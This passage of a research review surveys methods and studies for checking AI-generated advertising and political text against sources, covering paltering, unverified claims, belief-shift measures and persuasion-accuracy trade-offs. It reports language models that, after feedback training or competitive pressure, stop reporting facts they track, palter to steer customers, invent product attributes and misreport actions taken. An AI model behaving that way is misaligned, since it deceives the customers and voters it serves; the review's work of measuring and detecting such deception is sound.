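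| Unverified claims | "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time." | Not in the source |

Liang and colleagues' main experiment used 1,200 scenarios from a virtual shop. A customer asks an assistant which of three products has a certain feature. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of features, which may be incomplete. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, with the cheapest product listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed with no information about it. They compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

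Before this training, Llama 3 8B told customers that the cheapest product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it didn't and 20.9% of cases where the list was silent. Afterwards it did so in 67.9% and 84.5% of cases. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. The models seemed to keep track of the facts but to stop reporting them. Liang and colleagues measured this with an index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

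Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is 0 when the model's assertions follow its beliefs exactly (or always reverse them) and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. The estimate of the model's beliefs is rough because it comes from the probability of the first token of the model's answer to a direct question.

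A check against the feature list would catch those false claims. But paltering also increased by 57.8%, and it is harder to catch. In one scenario, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 model. Afterwards it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and praised it for being bagless and needing no battery. The feature list didn't specify that model's filter. A claim check would pass the price and the praise, though it might flag the assistant's remark that the vacuum was popular with customers. It would miss the main problem, that the answer steers a customer who needs a HEPA filter to a vacuum that may not have one.

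Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form lowered the value of customers' purchases, with the other three held constant. Paltering lowered it by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, while unverified claims lowered it by 0.58 before and 0.53 after. Paltering was therefore the most harmful form after training, and claim checks usually miss it.

The training results come from two small models that are now old. In the paper's other experiments, which used larger models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, all four forms became more common when the prompt told the assistant to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. A model that writes advertisements has a similar conflict of interest.

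Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each response contained each form. To test it, Liang and colleagues had ten people label each of 30 responses for each form and compared the model's judgments with the majority's labels.

| Form | Judge matches the majority | Same, corrected for chance (0 to 1) | Agreement among people (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | 83.3% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
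| Empty rhetoric | 70.0% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Paltering | 70.0% | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The judge did best on unverified claims, which an ordinary claim check can also find. With only 30 responses, its true agreement on paltering could be from about 52% to 83%. The judge matched the majority every time at least eight of the ten people agreed, but people agreed so little overall that this may have happened on only a few responses.

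The study's design may explain some of the disagreement about paltering. People saw only the question and the answer, so they had to guess whether the assistant had left out something important. Showing them the underlying facts would probably have made their labels more consistent. In a second study, people saw the judge's reasoning first, and 92% of their individual verdicts on paltering agreed with it. This shows they found the reasoning acceptable, but they might not have reached the same verdict on their own.

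### Checking the conclusion a reader would draw

One way to extend a claim check is to write out what a typical reader would conclude and check that too. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, do this for political claims with a system called TRACER (unrelated to DoorDash's TRACE). It starts from an ordinary verdict and adds five steps:

1. Sort the evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out.
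2. Write down the conclusion that the claim invites.
3. List the assumptions that this conclusion depends on.
4. For each assumption, ask whether the conclusion would become less likely if the assumption were false. Drop the assumption if it makes no difference.
5. Look for omitted evidence that bears on the remaining assumptions, and reconsider the verdict in its light.

One example is the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." An ordinary verifier rated it true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim implied Obama's policies were to blame, then found that electricity rates had risen faster under Bush. It changed the verdict to half-true.

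Tang and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, 406 of which they counted as half-true. Adding TRACER to an existing verifier raised the share of half-truths it caught from 37.9% to 66.8%, and the F1 score for half-truths from 44.4% to 60.5%. Precision was only 55.3%, or about 220 mistaken flags alongside 271 correct ones. The underlying model was GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better.

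The fourth step limits false alarms. Without it, the F1 score for half-truths was slightly higher, at 61.2%, but the average over true, half-true and false claims fell from 65.7% to 61.7%. Omitted evidence can cast doubt on some assumption behind almost any conclusion, so a checker has to assess whether the doubt matters.

The test differs from checking an advertisement in two ways. First, the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, whose writers had already looked for the missing context. Tang and colleagues removed the paragraphs that announce the rating, but hints can remain elsewhere. In *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), which uses the same kind of articles, annotators also removed sentences that imply the verdict. Second, the test's labels are broader than "true but misleading", because PolitiFact's "Half True" includes statements that are only partly accurate.

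PolitiFact's ratings suggest that half-truths are common in political advertising. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) reports that "Half True" made up 32% of the site's ratings of advertisements, compared with 22% of all its national ratings. People wrote those advertisements, and PolitiFact chose which ones to rate, so the figures don't show how often generated advertisements mislead.

### Searching the source for omitted facts

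Another approach starts from the source. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, split the source into single facts and check what the text does with each one. A model first weights each fact from 1 to 3 (decisive for the reader's conclusion). It then scores the text's treatment of the fact from 0 to 1 on each of four questions, which correspond to Grice's maxims:

- Does the text omit or bury the fact?
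- Does it distort the fact or invent details about it?
- Does it change the subject to avoid the fact?
- Does it obscure the fact with vague or technical language?

Each fact's manipulation score is the average of its four scores, and the text's score is the weighted average of the manipulation scores of all the facts.

Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in scenarios with pressure to deceive, such as a financial adviser being pushed to misstate risks. Two experts labelled each response as deceptive or honest. On the same scale as the MontageLie results, DECOR with GPT-4o scored 93.5, compared with 89.9 for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. It scored 91.0 without the weights, and 89.1 without either the weights or the splitting of the source. With Claude Opus 4.6, DECOR scored 97.4.

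These scores are much higher than those on MontageLie, but the task is easier because many of the deceptive responses probably contained outright falsehoods. Removing the question about distortion and invention hurt DECOR's results the most, which suggests that much of its success came from catching errors that an ordinary claim check might also find. DECOR did far worse on 47 longer conversations about subjects such as fraud and product promotion, scoring 65.4. The simple prompt scored 39.9, worse than guessing.

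An overall average can also hide a single serious omission. Suppose an advertisement correctly gives the vacuum's battery times, noise level and compatibility with a HEPA filter, but omits that the filter is "sold separately". The omitted fact scores 1 for omission and 0 on the other questions, for an average of 0.25. If the sheet's five facts have equal weight, the advertisement scores 0.05 out of 1, which looks harmless. For advertising, it would be better to review every decisive fact that the text omits, however low the overall score.

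Sometimes the source also omits the missing fact. For example, a candidate's official biography may not mention a lost court case. Two systems for detecting misinformation look for omissions by comparing a news story with other coverage. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) retrieves reports from the same period and has a model write out what each report includes that a given sentence leaves out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) also asks the model why the writer might have left something out. An advertiser could similarly compare its text with independent reviews or test reports, separately from the check against the product sheet.

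### Comparing beliefs after the text and after the source

A more direct test compares what readers believe after reading the text with what they believe after reading the source. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulate this comparison for news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture. A model describes the event based on the preview alone, then based on the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the two descriptions differ substantially on the nature or implications of the event.

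Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews independently, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which the two models agreed. The benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Three people checked the labels of the 1,000 test items and found them more than 94% accurate. The table shows how several models that can read images did on the test items. OMGuard is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained to compare the two interpretations.

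| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42% | 5% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 76% | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% | 79% |
| OMGuard (8B) | 88% | 16% | 86% |

The reasoning versions wrongly flagged many more sound previews as misleading, and at the larger size they caught no more of the misleading ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model treats small, harmless differences as misleading. These figures are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the benchmark leaves out previews on which Gemini and GPT-4.1 disagreed.

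Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure beliefs in conversations. In one task, a seller knows five facts about a house and tries to persuade a buyer to come and see it. A separate model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact before and after the conversation:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of seller's messages

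A positive result means the seller's messages left the buyer further from the truth. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the vacuum comes with a filter, and reading "HEPA-ready" raises that to 80%. Since the box contains no filter, the buyer is now 0.5 further from the truth, although the advertisement said nothing false.

On 60 conversations from four tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.788 with people's ratings of how deceptive the conversations were, compared with 0.609 for counting false statements. This is good evidence that people judge deception partly by its effect on the listener. But the listener was a language model that hadn't been told to be suspicious, and real buyers may expect a seller to exaggerate.

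Developers can also use the measure in training. When Abdulhai and colleagues penalised a small model for leaving the buyer with false beliefs, it scored 0.11 for misalignment, against 0.49 for a similar model with standard training. It also scored lower on the selling task (0.40 against 0.53), so some of the persuasiveness may have depended on misleading the buyer.

A panel of real people avoids the problem with simulated readers, though it costs more. The company can randomly assign some people to read the advertisement and others to read the product sheet, then ask both groups the same questions. Simulated readers would still help the company decide which lines to test with a panel.

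### The risk of flagging too much

One objection is that implied claims depend on the reader. Someone can draw a false conclusion from almost any advertisement, so a checker that looks for such conclusions may flag nearly everything. The results above give this some support. People agreed little on which answers contained paltering, nearly half of TRACER's half-true flags were wrong, and reasoning models reported problems in sound headlines.

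As with ordinary claim checks, false flags are a bigger problem when few lines are misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advertising lines mislead readers. At the rates in the table, OMGuard would catch 88 of them but wrongly flag 144 others, so only 38% of its flags would be correct. The large Qwen model without reasoning would catch 76 and wrongly flag 36, so 68% of its flags would be correct. A company that can't review many flags might prefer the Qwen model even though it misses more misleading lines.

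A company can measure what readers conclude without acting on every conclusion someone might draw. It can limit the check to matters that affect a purchase, such as the price and what comes in the box, and flag an implied claim only if the source contradicts it. It can also set a minimum share of readers who must draw the conclusion, similar to the US legal test of whether an advertisement misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. A false alarm about an implied claim is often easy to fix, since adding a short qualifier does little harm even if few readers needed it.

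This reply seems convincing for definite conclusions that the source can settle, but it works less well for vague impressions. Some readers may take "The clean your family deserves" to mean that the vacuum is good for their health, while others will take it to mean nothing. If a panel doesn't show that many readers reach the same conclusion, the checker has no implied claim to test.

### An extended check of "HEPA-ready"

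"HEPA-ready" is a good candidate for an extended check because it suggests a definite conclusion that can be confirmed or ruled out from the sheet. The check combines several of the methods above.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Check the literal claim | The vacuum is compatible with a HEPA filter: **supported** |
| Write out what a buyer may conclude | The vacuum comes with a HEPA filter |
| Search the sheet for omitted facts about the filter | "Sold separately" |
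| Check the conclusion as a claim | The vacuum comes with a HEPA filter: **contradicted** |
| Put the omitted fact back and see whether the conclusion survives | "HEPA-ready (filter sold separately)" no longer suggests that the box contains a filter |

The company should record the two verdicts separately, because the advertisement's literal claims are faithful to the source and the contradiction concerns a conclusion that only some buyers will draw.

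A panel can show how many buyers infer that the box includes a filter. One group reads the original advertisement, a second reads the version with the qualifier, and a third reads the product sheet. Everyone answers "What comes in the box?" in their own words. The question is open so that it doesn't suggest a filter.

Suppose 40% of the first group mention a HEPA filter, compared with 5% of those who read the sheet. With 200 people in each group, the 35-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The qualifier adds three words, the most that Li and colleagues allowed when they had models correct misleading headlines. If close to 5% of the second group mention a HEPA filter, those three words are enough to fix the line.

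## What claim checks have found in generated product marketing

Few researchers have checked generated sales copy against its source, and hardly any have split the text into claims and tested each one. Their results suggest that models reproduce prices and sizes fairly reliably, but materials and features less reliably. Models also seem to invent more when they compete for customers. It is hard to say how much more, because one of the best-known figures amounts to about three sales pitches in a thousand.

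### Models trained to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou gave two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon and told them to write a one-paragraph sales pitch that stayed true to the description. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography. Each customer compared two pitches for the same product, wrote down some thoughts and chose one.

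The models trained on 1,024 products in one of two ways. The first, which the paper calls rejection fine-tuning, taught a model to imitate the pitches most customers had chosen. The second, text feedback, also had the model predict the customers' written thoughts, because a comment contains more information than a choice alone. Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on another 1,024 products. Llama won 56.3% of these contests after imitation training and 55.9% after feedback training. Qwen won only 50.1% and 50.5%.

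GPT-4o then judged each pitch as a whole, alongside the product description, by answering one yes-or-no question: did the pitch "directly or indirectly recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice? The question uses language from consumer law. It isn't about whether the description supports the pitch, and a strict reader might apply it only to pitches that encourage bad conduct.

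After feedback training, the share of Llama's pitches that the judge flagged rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou report a 14.0% rise, which is correct as a relative change but amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The judge checked all the pitches three times. Its flag rates convert to 18, 26 and 26 pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after, so the whole increase comes from the first round.

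The share of Qwen's marketing flagged as deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with imitation training (+57.1%) and to 1.27% with feedback training (+39.6%). But Qwen hardly sold any better, which fits poorly with the idea that models increase sales by being less honest. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the gain comes from imitation training and the rise from feedback training. With imitation training, Llama's flagged share rose by only 5.7%.

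The clearest example of an invented claim is in the pitches for a Garmin watch case. The untrained model didn't describe the case's material. After imitation training it wrote "high-quality materials", and after feedback training it wrote "soft and flexible silicone material". Silicone isn't in the product description. A claim check would probably treat "high-quality materials" as puffery and mark the silicone as "not in the source". El and Zou call the silicone claim a clear misrepresentation, but it may be true, since plenty of watch cases are silicone.

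### Correcting the sales figures

To test the judge, El and Zou labelled ten positive and ten negative examples by hand for each question. On the sales question, the paper reports that the judge missed two of the positive examples and got all the negative ones right, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 1.00. The table shows the results of the correction formula from the section on scoring with these values, and then with a slightly lower specificity.

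| Specificity | Llama before training | Llama after feedback training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.85% | 3.25% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.62% | 2.03% | 25% |
| 0.98 | 0.36% | 0.77% | 114% |
| 0.97 | Below zero | Below zero | None |

The absolute rise stays at about 0.4 points, but the relative rise could be almost any size. Ten negative examples are too few to settle this, because a judge with a specificity of 0.97 would get all ten right about 74% of the time.

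The two errors may also have been false alarms. Deceptive pitches were so rare that the easiest way to find ten positive examples would have been to take them from the pitches the judge had flagged. If they were chosen that way, the judge wrongly flagged two of the ten, and the corrected rates would be about 1.8% before training and 2.1% after, plus any deceptive pitches it missed.

In an experiment with 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, participants preferred the feedback-trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The paper's significance test treats these choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the paper reports. The experiment also did not examine whether people preferred these descriptions because of their unsupported claims.

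### Campaign statements and social media posts

El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign statements based on congressional candidates' biographies, and with social media posts based on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They again instructed the models to stay faithful to the source while making the text as appealing as possible.

For both tasks, the judge counted as "disinformation" only numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that the prompt didn't explicitly contain. A campaign statement with an invented endorsement or a false account of a vote would therefore pass, while one that correctly worked out "12 years in office" from two dates might be flagged. The judge also checked campaign statements for charged populist language, such as "take back", and posts for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

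The table gives the share of messages that the judge flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Question | Model | Before | After imitation training | After feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign: new numbers | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Campaign: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
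| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Posts: new numbers | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Posts: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Qwen's posts changed most, with about 32 more containing new numbers after feedback training. The rate was almost the same each time the judge checked the posts. In one, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but the post gave the figure as 80. Llama's posts won more contests after training, yet fewer of them contained new numbers. Llama's rate had started much higher than Qwen's, and after feedback training the two were close.

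The rise was smaller in campaign statements, where 13 to 16 more statements contained new numbers. Populist language was far more common, but it is mostly a matter of tone. After training, one candidate's statement attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which a checker would probably treat as opinion.

Several of these results depended on the simulated audience. In a second version of the experiment, the simulated customers, voters and readers had only an age, sex, education level, income and type of home area. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. But the average change in new numbers was zero for campaign statements, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. New numbers in posts rose by 9.2% on average, but only because one of the four trained models had a large rise that outweighed falls in the other three.

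Populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased with this audience. The share of Llama's pitches that the judge flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after feedback training, or about 12 more pitches. The share was higher after training in every round of judging. This is better evidence than the abstract's 14.0% that competition makes sales pitches less honest. The judge is still a weak point, since it matched the human labels on only 18 of 20 examples for four of the questions and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

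### Honesty instructions and reputation penalties

The models in *Moloch's Bargain* misled some customers despite an instruction to stay true to the description. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions directly in a simulated marketplace built from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. A model playing a merchant sees some of a product's true attributes and the rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. The researchers compare each attribute the model adds with the product's full record. A correct guess about an attribute the merchant couldn't see counts as true, so the measure is closer to factual accuracy than to faithfulness.

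The prompt told merchants to list only attributes that their product had. When it also pressed them to beat their rivals, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added were invented, depending on the model and the type of pressure. These percentages exclude attributes copied from the record, so a listing with ten true copied attributes and one invented addition would score 100%.

One version of the prompt bluntly called beating competitors the merchant's "ONLY objective". Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take as permission to ignore the honesty instruction. The experiment therefore measures whether a model obeys the instruction to be honest or the conflicting instruction to win. An advertiser who gives only the honesty instruction should see lower rates of invented claims. Merchants whose products had no close rivals invented very little.

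Rewording the honesty instruction didn't stop the models from inventing claims. Yang and colleagues tried six versions, including a polite request, a strict rule, an ethical appeal and a checklist. When the prompt made winning the only objective, the share of invented additions ranged from 43% to 93% with an honesty instruction and from 82% to 99% without one. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty made a large difference, and only for two of the four models. The share fell to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma 3 27B and 72% for Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

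Yang and colleagues then gave lying a cost. They assume that the marketplace can't check attributes and sees only complaints, so it lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate and r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The threshold τ is the complaint rate the marketplace allows without penalty, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The constant c sets the overall severity. The slope λ makes the penalty harsher for well-rated sellers, because buyers are slower to question their false claims. With the study's λ of about 3.6, the best-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as the worst-rated one for the same complaints.

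Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty that forgave no complaints. The dishonest merchants hardly reacted to the penalty alone, apparently because the models didn't connect their falling sales with their invented claims. They reacted once a program added a note, after each fall in reputation, that their last change to the listing was hurting them. With a permanent reminder in the prompt, the share of invented additions settled at 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. The share stayed near 50% when every prompt explained the link between false claims, complaints and sales.

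The complaints came from a formula, which seriously limits these results. Someone who buys a shirt described as organic may never find out that it isn't, and so never complain. A company that writes its own copy has the simpler option of checking the claims against its product record before publishing them.

### Which kinds of claims go wrong

Property listings are convenient to check because their basic facts are already stored in separate fields. *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of exact and approximate attributes that also appears in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The paper's system uses a home's data to predict which selling points a human agent would mention, then adds points that suit the particular buyer, and GPT-4o writes the description. About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market compared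 descriptions without knowing who or what had written them, and they preferred the system's descriptions to human agents' about 70% of the time.

The system's descriptions and those of an ordinary GPT-4o were mostly faithful, while human agents' descriptions scored lower on faithfulness. GPT-4o did the checking, and it checked only the listed attributes that each description mentioned. The paper presents the results only as a chart.

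Wu and colleagues trace the human agents' lower score to vague figures rather than invented features. One example is "nearly 2,000" square feet for a home of 1,828. They doubt whether this counts as a real error, but it exaggerates the size by 9%, and some participants complained about such language. A model fine-tuned on the agents' descriptions also scored lower, for the same reason. Models without this fine-tuning tended to copy figures exactly, but this one no longer did. That supports the worry raised in the first section about training on human copy.

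In a later version of the paper, *AI Realtor*, people repeated the check and ranked the human-written and generated descriptions in much the same order as GPT-4o had on exact attributes, but not on approximate ones.

Neither version checks the selling points themselves. The part of the system that decides whether a home has a feature such as "bright room" was right 69% of the time, and the people who labelled these features often disagreed with one another. Some descriptions also compared a home with others, which the home's own listing data can't confirm. One called a flat's storage "a rarity in similarly priced listings", which won over a participant. Another put a flat in the top 2% for amenities, which a participant called nonsense.

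This kind of test also misses features the model invented, and some of these get published. RICS, a professional body for surveyors, describes a ChatGPT-written listing that a property company's branch in New South Wales published without checking it properly. The listing praised the home's closeness to Farley Primary School and Farley High School, neither of which exists.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, start from the text instead, so their check can catch such inventions. They tested eight shopping assistants, each a model with 20 to 35 billion parameters, in conversations with a simulated customer. A model extracts the claims from each assistant's replies and sorts them into three types:

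- **Numbers:** a program compares prices, stock levels and totals with the catalogue and the customer's basket.
- **Actions:** if an assistant reports that it has added something to the basket, the log of its actions must contain a matching step.
- **Attributes:** a second model compares claims about materials, features and so on with the product's catalogue entry. It labels each one as supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded.

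Between 1.1% and 4.5% of claims about numbers failed, depending on the assistant. Six assistants failed on 5.0% to 6.3% of claims about attributes, but GPT-OSS 20B failed on 23.6% and Qwen3 30B on 25.2%. Both were about as accurate as the others on numbers, so checking only prices would have missed their attribute errors. Between 5.0% and 15.8% of claims about actions failed. Unlike a printed advertisement, a shop's chatbot makes such claims, and checking only against the product sheet wouldn't catch the failures.

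Part of the gap between numbers and attributes may come from the method, because a program checked the numbers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the attributes. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde didn't compare Claude's verdicts with human labels. When GPT-5.4 rescored 300 conversations from two of the assistants, its overall accuracy scores for claims were on average 5.2 percentage points lower than the original scores. A disagreement that large makes it unwise to rank the six better assistants, but it doesn't account for a fourfold difference. The experiment didn't reward the assistants for sales, whereas the models in *Machine Bullshit* were trained for customer satisfaction. The assistants may therefore behave worse in a shop that rewards them for sales.

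### What Amazon reports about its own advertisements

Retailers have far more generated copy than academic researchers do, but they also have an interest in showing that it is safe to publish. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, mostly by Amazon employees, gives the most detailed account. Claude Haiku wrote short headlines and descriptions for 10,000 search terms, based on matching products. Human reviewers accepted 97.21% of 150,000 pieces of copy. Of the rejected pieces, 13.92% contained overclaims, or about 580 pieces (0.4% of the total).

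A second review of a sample of the reviewers' decisions found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. If the sample was representative, the reviewers wrongly accepted about 4,400 pieces, which is more than they rejected in total. About 4.9% of the copy would then have deserved rejection, compared with the 2.79% they rejected. The paper doesn't report how many of the missed pieces contained false claims.

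The low rate of overclaiming may be partly due to the format. Headlines had to fit within 30 characters, which leaves little room for claims, and reviewers rejected copy more often for being too specific than for overclaiming. The rule against overly specific copy makes sense because an advertisement for a search term has to suit many products, but it favours vague lines with nothing to check.

Amazon's team also built an automated reviewer. Simple rules first remove copy with banned terms or formatting faults. A model then scores the rest from 0 to 5 on relevance and generality, checking it against the product data for false or exaggerated claims. The system agreed with human reviewers 89.57% of the time. On copy with the same human approval rate as the 150,000 pieces, a system that approved everything would agree with them 97.21% of the time, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of safety.

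### What the studies agree on, and why their rates differ

Both studies of competition found that models told to be truthful still made unsupported claims. The evidence that competition makes this worse is strong in the simulated marketplace and weaker in *Moloch's Bargain*. The property and shopping studies both found that models usually get listed figures right. Their harder cases, like the silicone watch case, involve descriptions that aren't in the source, which a check limited to prices and sizes would miss.

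The error rates range from under 1% to 80%, mainly because each study counts something different. The last column of the table applies each measure to the vacuum advertisement, treating the product sheet as the complete record.

| Study | What the rate counts | Reported rate | Vacuum advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou, sales pitches | Whole pitches that the judge flags | 0.9% to 2.6% | 0 or 1 of 1 |
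| Wu and colleagues | Mentioned attributes that are wrong | Chart only | 1 of 2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Added attributes that the product lacks | 63% to 80% | 2 of 2 |
| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | Claims that fail, by type | 1% to 25% | 3 of 4 |

The property measure counts only the battery life, which is wrong, and the compatibility with a HEPA filter, which is right, so the advertisement's error rate is 50%. The marketplace measure counts only the two additions, "Quieter than ever" and "Chosen by thousands", which gives 100%. Counting all four claims gives 75%. These rates differ even when everyone agrees on the verdict for each claim.

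The choice of source matters as much. Yang and colleagues use a fuller record than the merchant saw, which lowers the rate. At the other extreme, *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) checks each listing against attributes its own system predicted from a photograph. If the system mistakes a canvas bag for leather and then describes a leather bag, the listing counts as correct. The paper acknowledges this limit and proposes having people compare the listings with the pictures.

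Differences within a study are more informative, because the products, the questions and the judge stay the same. A shop choosing between two of the assistants could reasonably avoid one that made four times as many unsupported attribute claims, but couldn't use that rate to predict how many false claims its own advertisements would contain.

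## What claim checks have found in generated campaign and advocacy text

Researchers have checked far more generated political text than generated sales copy. A UK study of 466,769 claims found that the methods that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. A study of elections in three countries found that models were less accurate when they argued for right-leaning candidates. Both studies compared the text with the open web, so they measure factual accuracy. They can't measure faithfulness to a source because the models had no source document.

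### Checking against the web or against a manifesto

In both studies, researchers gave a model a position or candidate to argue for and instructions on how to argue. The model took its facts from memory or, in one experiment, partly from a web search. In the campaign task in *Moloch's Bargain*, the model instead wrote from a candidate's biography.

If a party had a model write messages from its manifesto, the two kinds of check would often give different results, as in these invented examples.

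| Line in the message | Checked against the manifesto | Checked against the web |
|---|---|---|
| "We will freeze rents for two years" | Supported, because the manifesto promises it | Accurate only as a report of the promise |
| "Rents have risen by 30% since 2015" | Supported, because the manifesto gives this figure | Inaccurate, because official statistics put the rise at 22% |
| "Most tenants want a rent freeze" | Not in the source | Accurate, because a recent poll found this |

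A web check would flag the party's own mistake about rents but not the model's addition about tenants.

A charity's annual report may record that its clinic treated 4,000 patients, a figure published nowhere else. Someone checking generated text against the report can confirm the figure immediately, but would find nothing through a web search.

The error rates in this section therefore can't predict how a model would perform with a manifesto or report in its prompt. The model would need fewer facts from memory and would probably invent less, but any true claims it added that weren't in the source would count against it.

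### Accuracy and persuasion in the UK study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the position again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 positions and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

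GPT-4o then extracted the claims from the models' messages, selecting, splitting and decontextualising them in a single call. It had to list every checkable claim, with any place, date, source or qualification that affected the meaning, and leave out common knowledge. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short reason and links to its sources.

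The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy. That threshold is lenient, since a claim rated 55 passes. The scale also has no option for claims that can't be confirmed or refuted using the web, so the checker has to give them a number anyway.

Some claims can't be shown to be true or false. One of the eight persuasion strategies asked the model to tell a story about someone it had recently spoken to online. The model had no such person to draw on, so the prompt in effect asked it to invent one. A web search can't refute a story about an unnamed stranger, but a checker comparing it with a campaign's file of real testimonials would mark it "not in the source".

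Supplying information was the most persuasive strategy. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also lowered accuracy, by amounts that varied widely between models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 78% with the other strategies and 62% with this one. The drop was 5 points for the August 2024 version and 28 points for xAI's Grok 3.

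The number of inaccurate claims grew faster than their share of all claims, because the models also made more claims. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. That implies at least nine inaccurate claims in a typical conversation, up from about two.

The prompt's wording may explain part of the drop, because it called for specific studies, expert opinions and evidence the participant was unlikely to know. Obscure facts and citations are easy to get wrong, and none of the persuasion prompts included an instruction to keep to true claims. A campaign that asked for well-known facts, or supplied the facts itself, might lose less accuracy.

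Hackenburg and colleagues also trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, to persuade. One method taught them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. The table also compares the two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained differently.

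| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Training on persuasive text doesn't always reduce accuracy. The imitation method improved it, but barely increased persuasion. The reward model reduced accuracy slightly, and the large drop in the last row is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published what changed between the versions.

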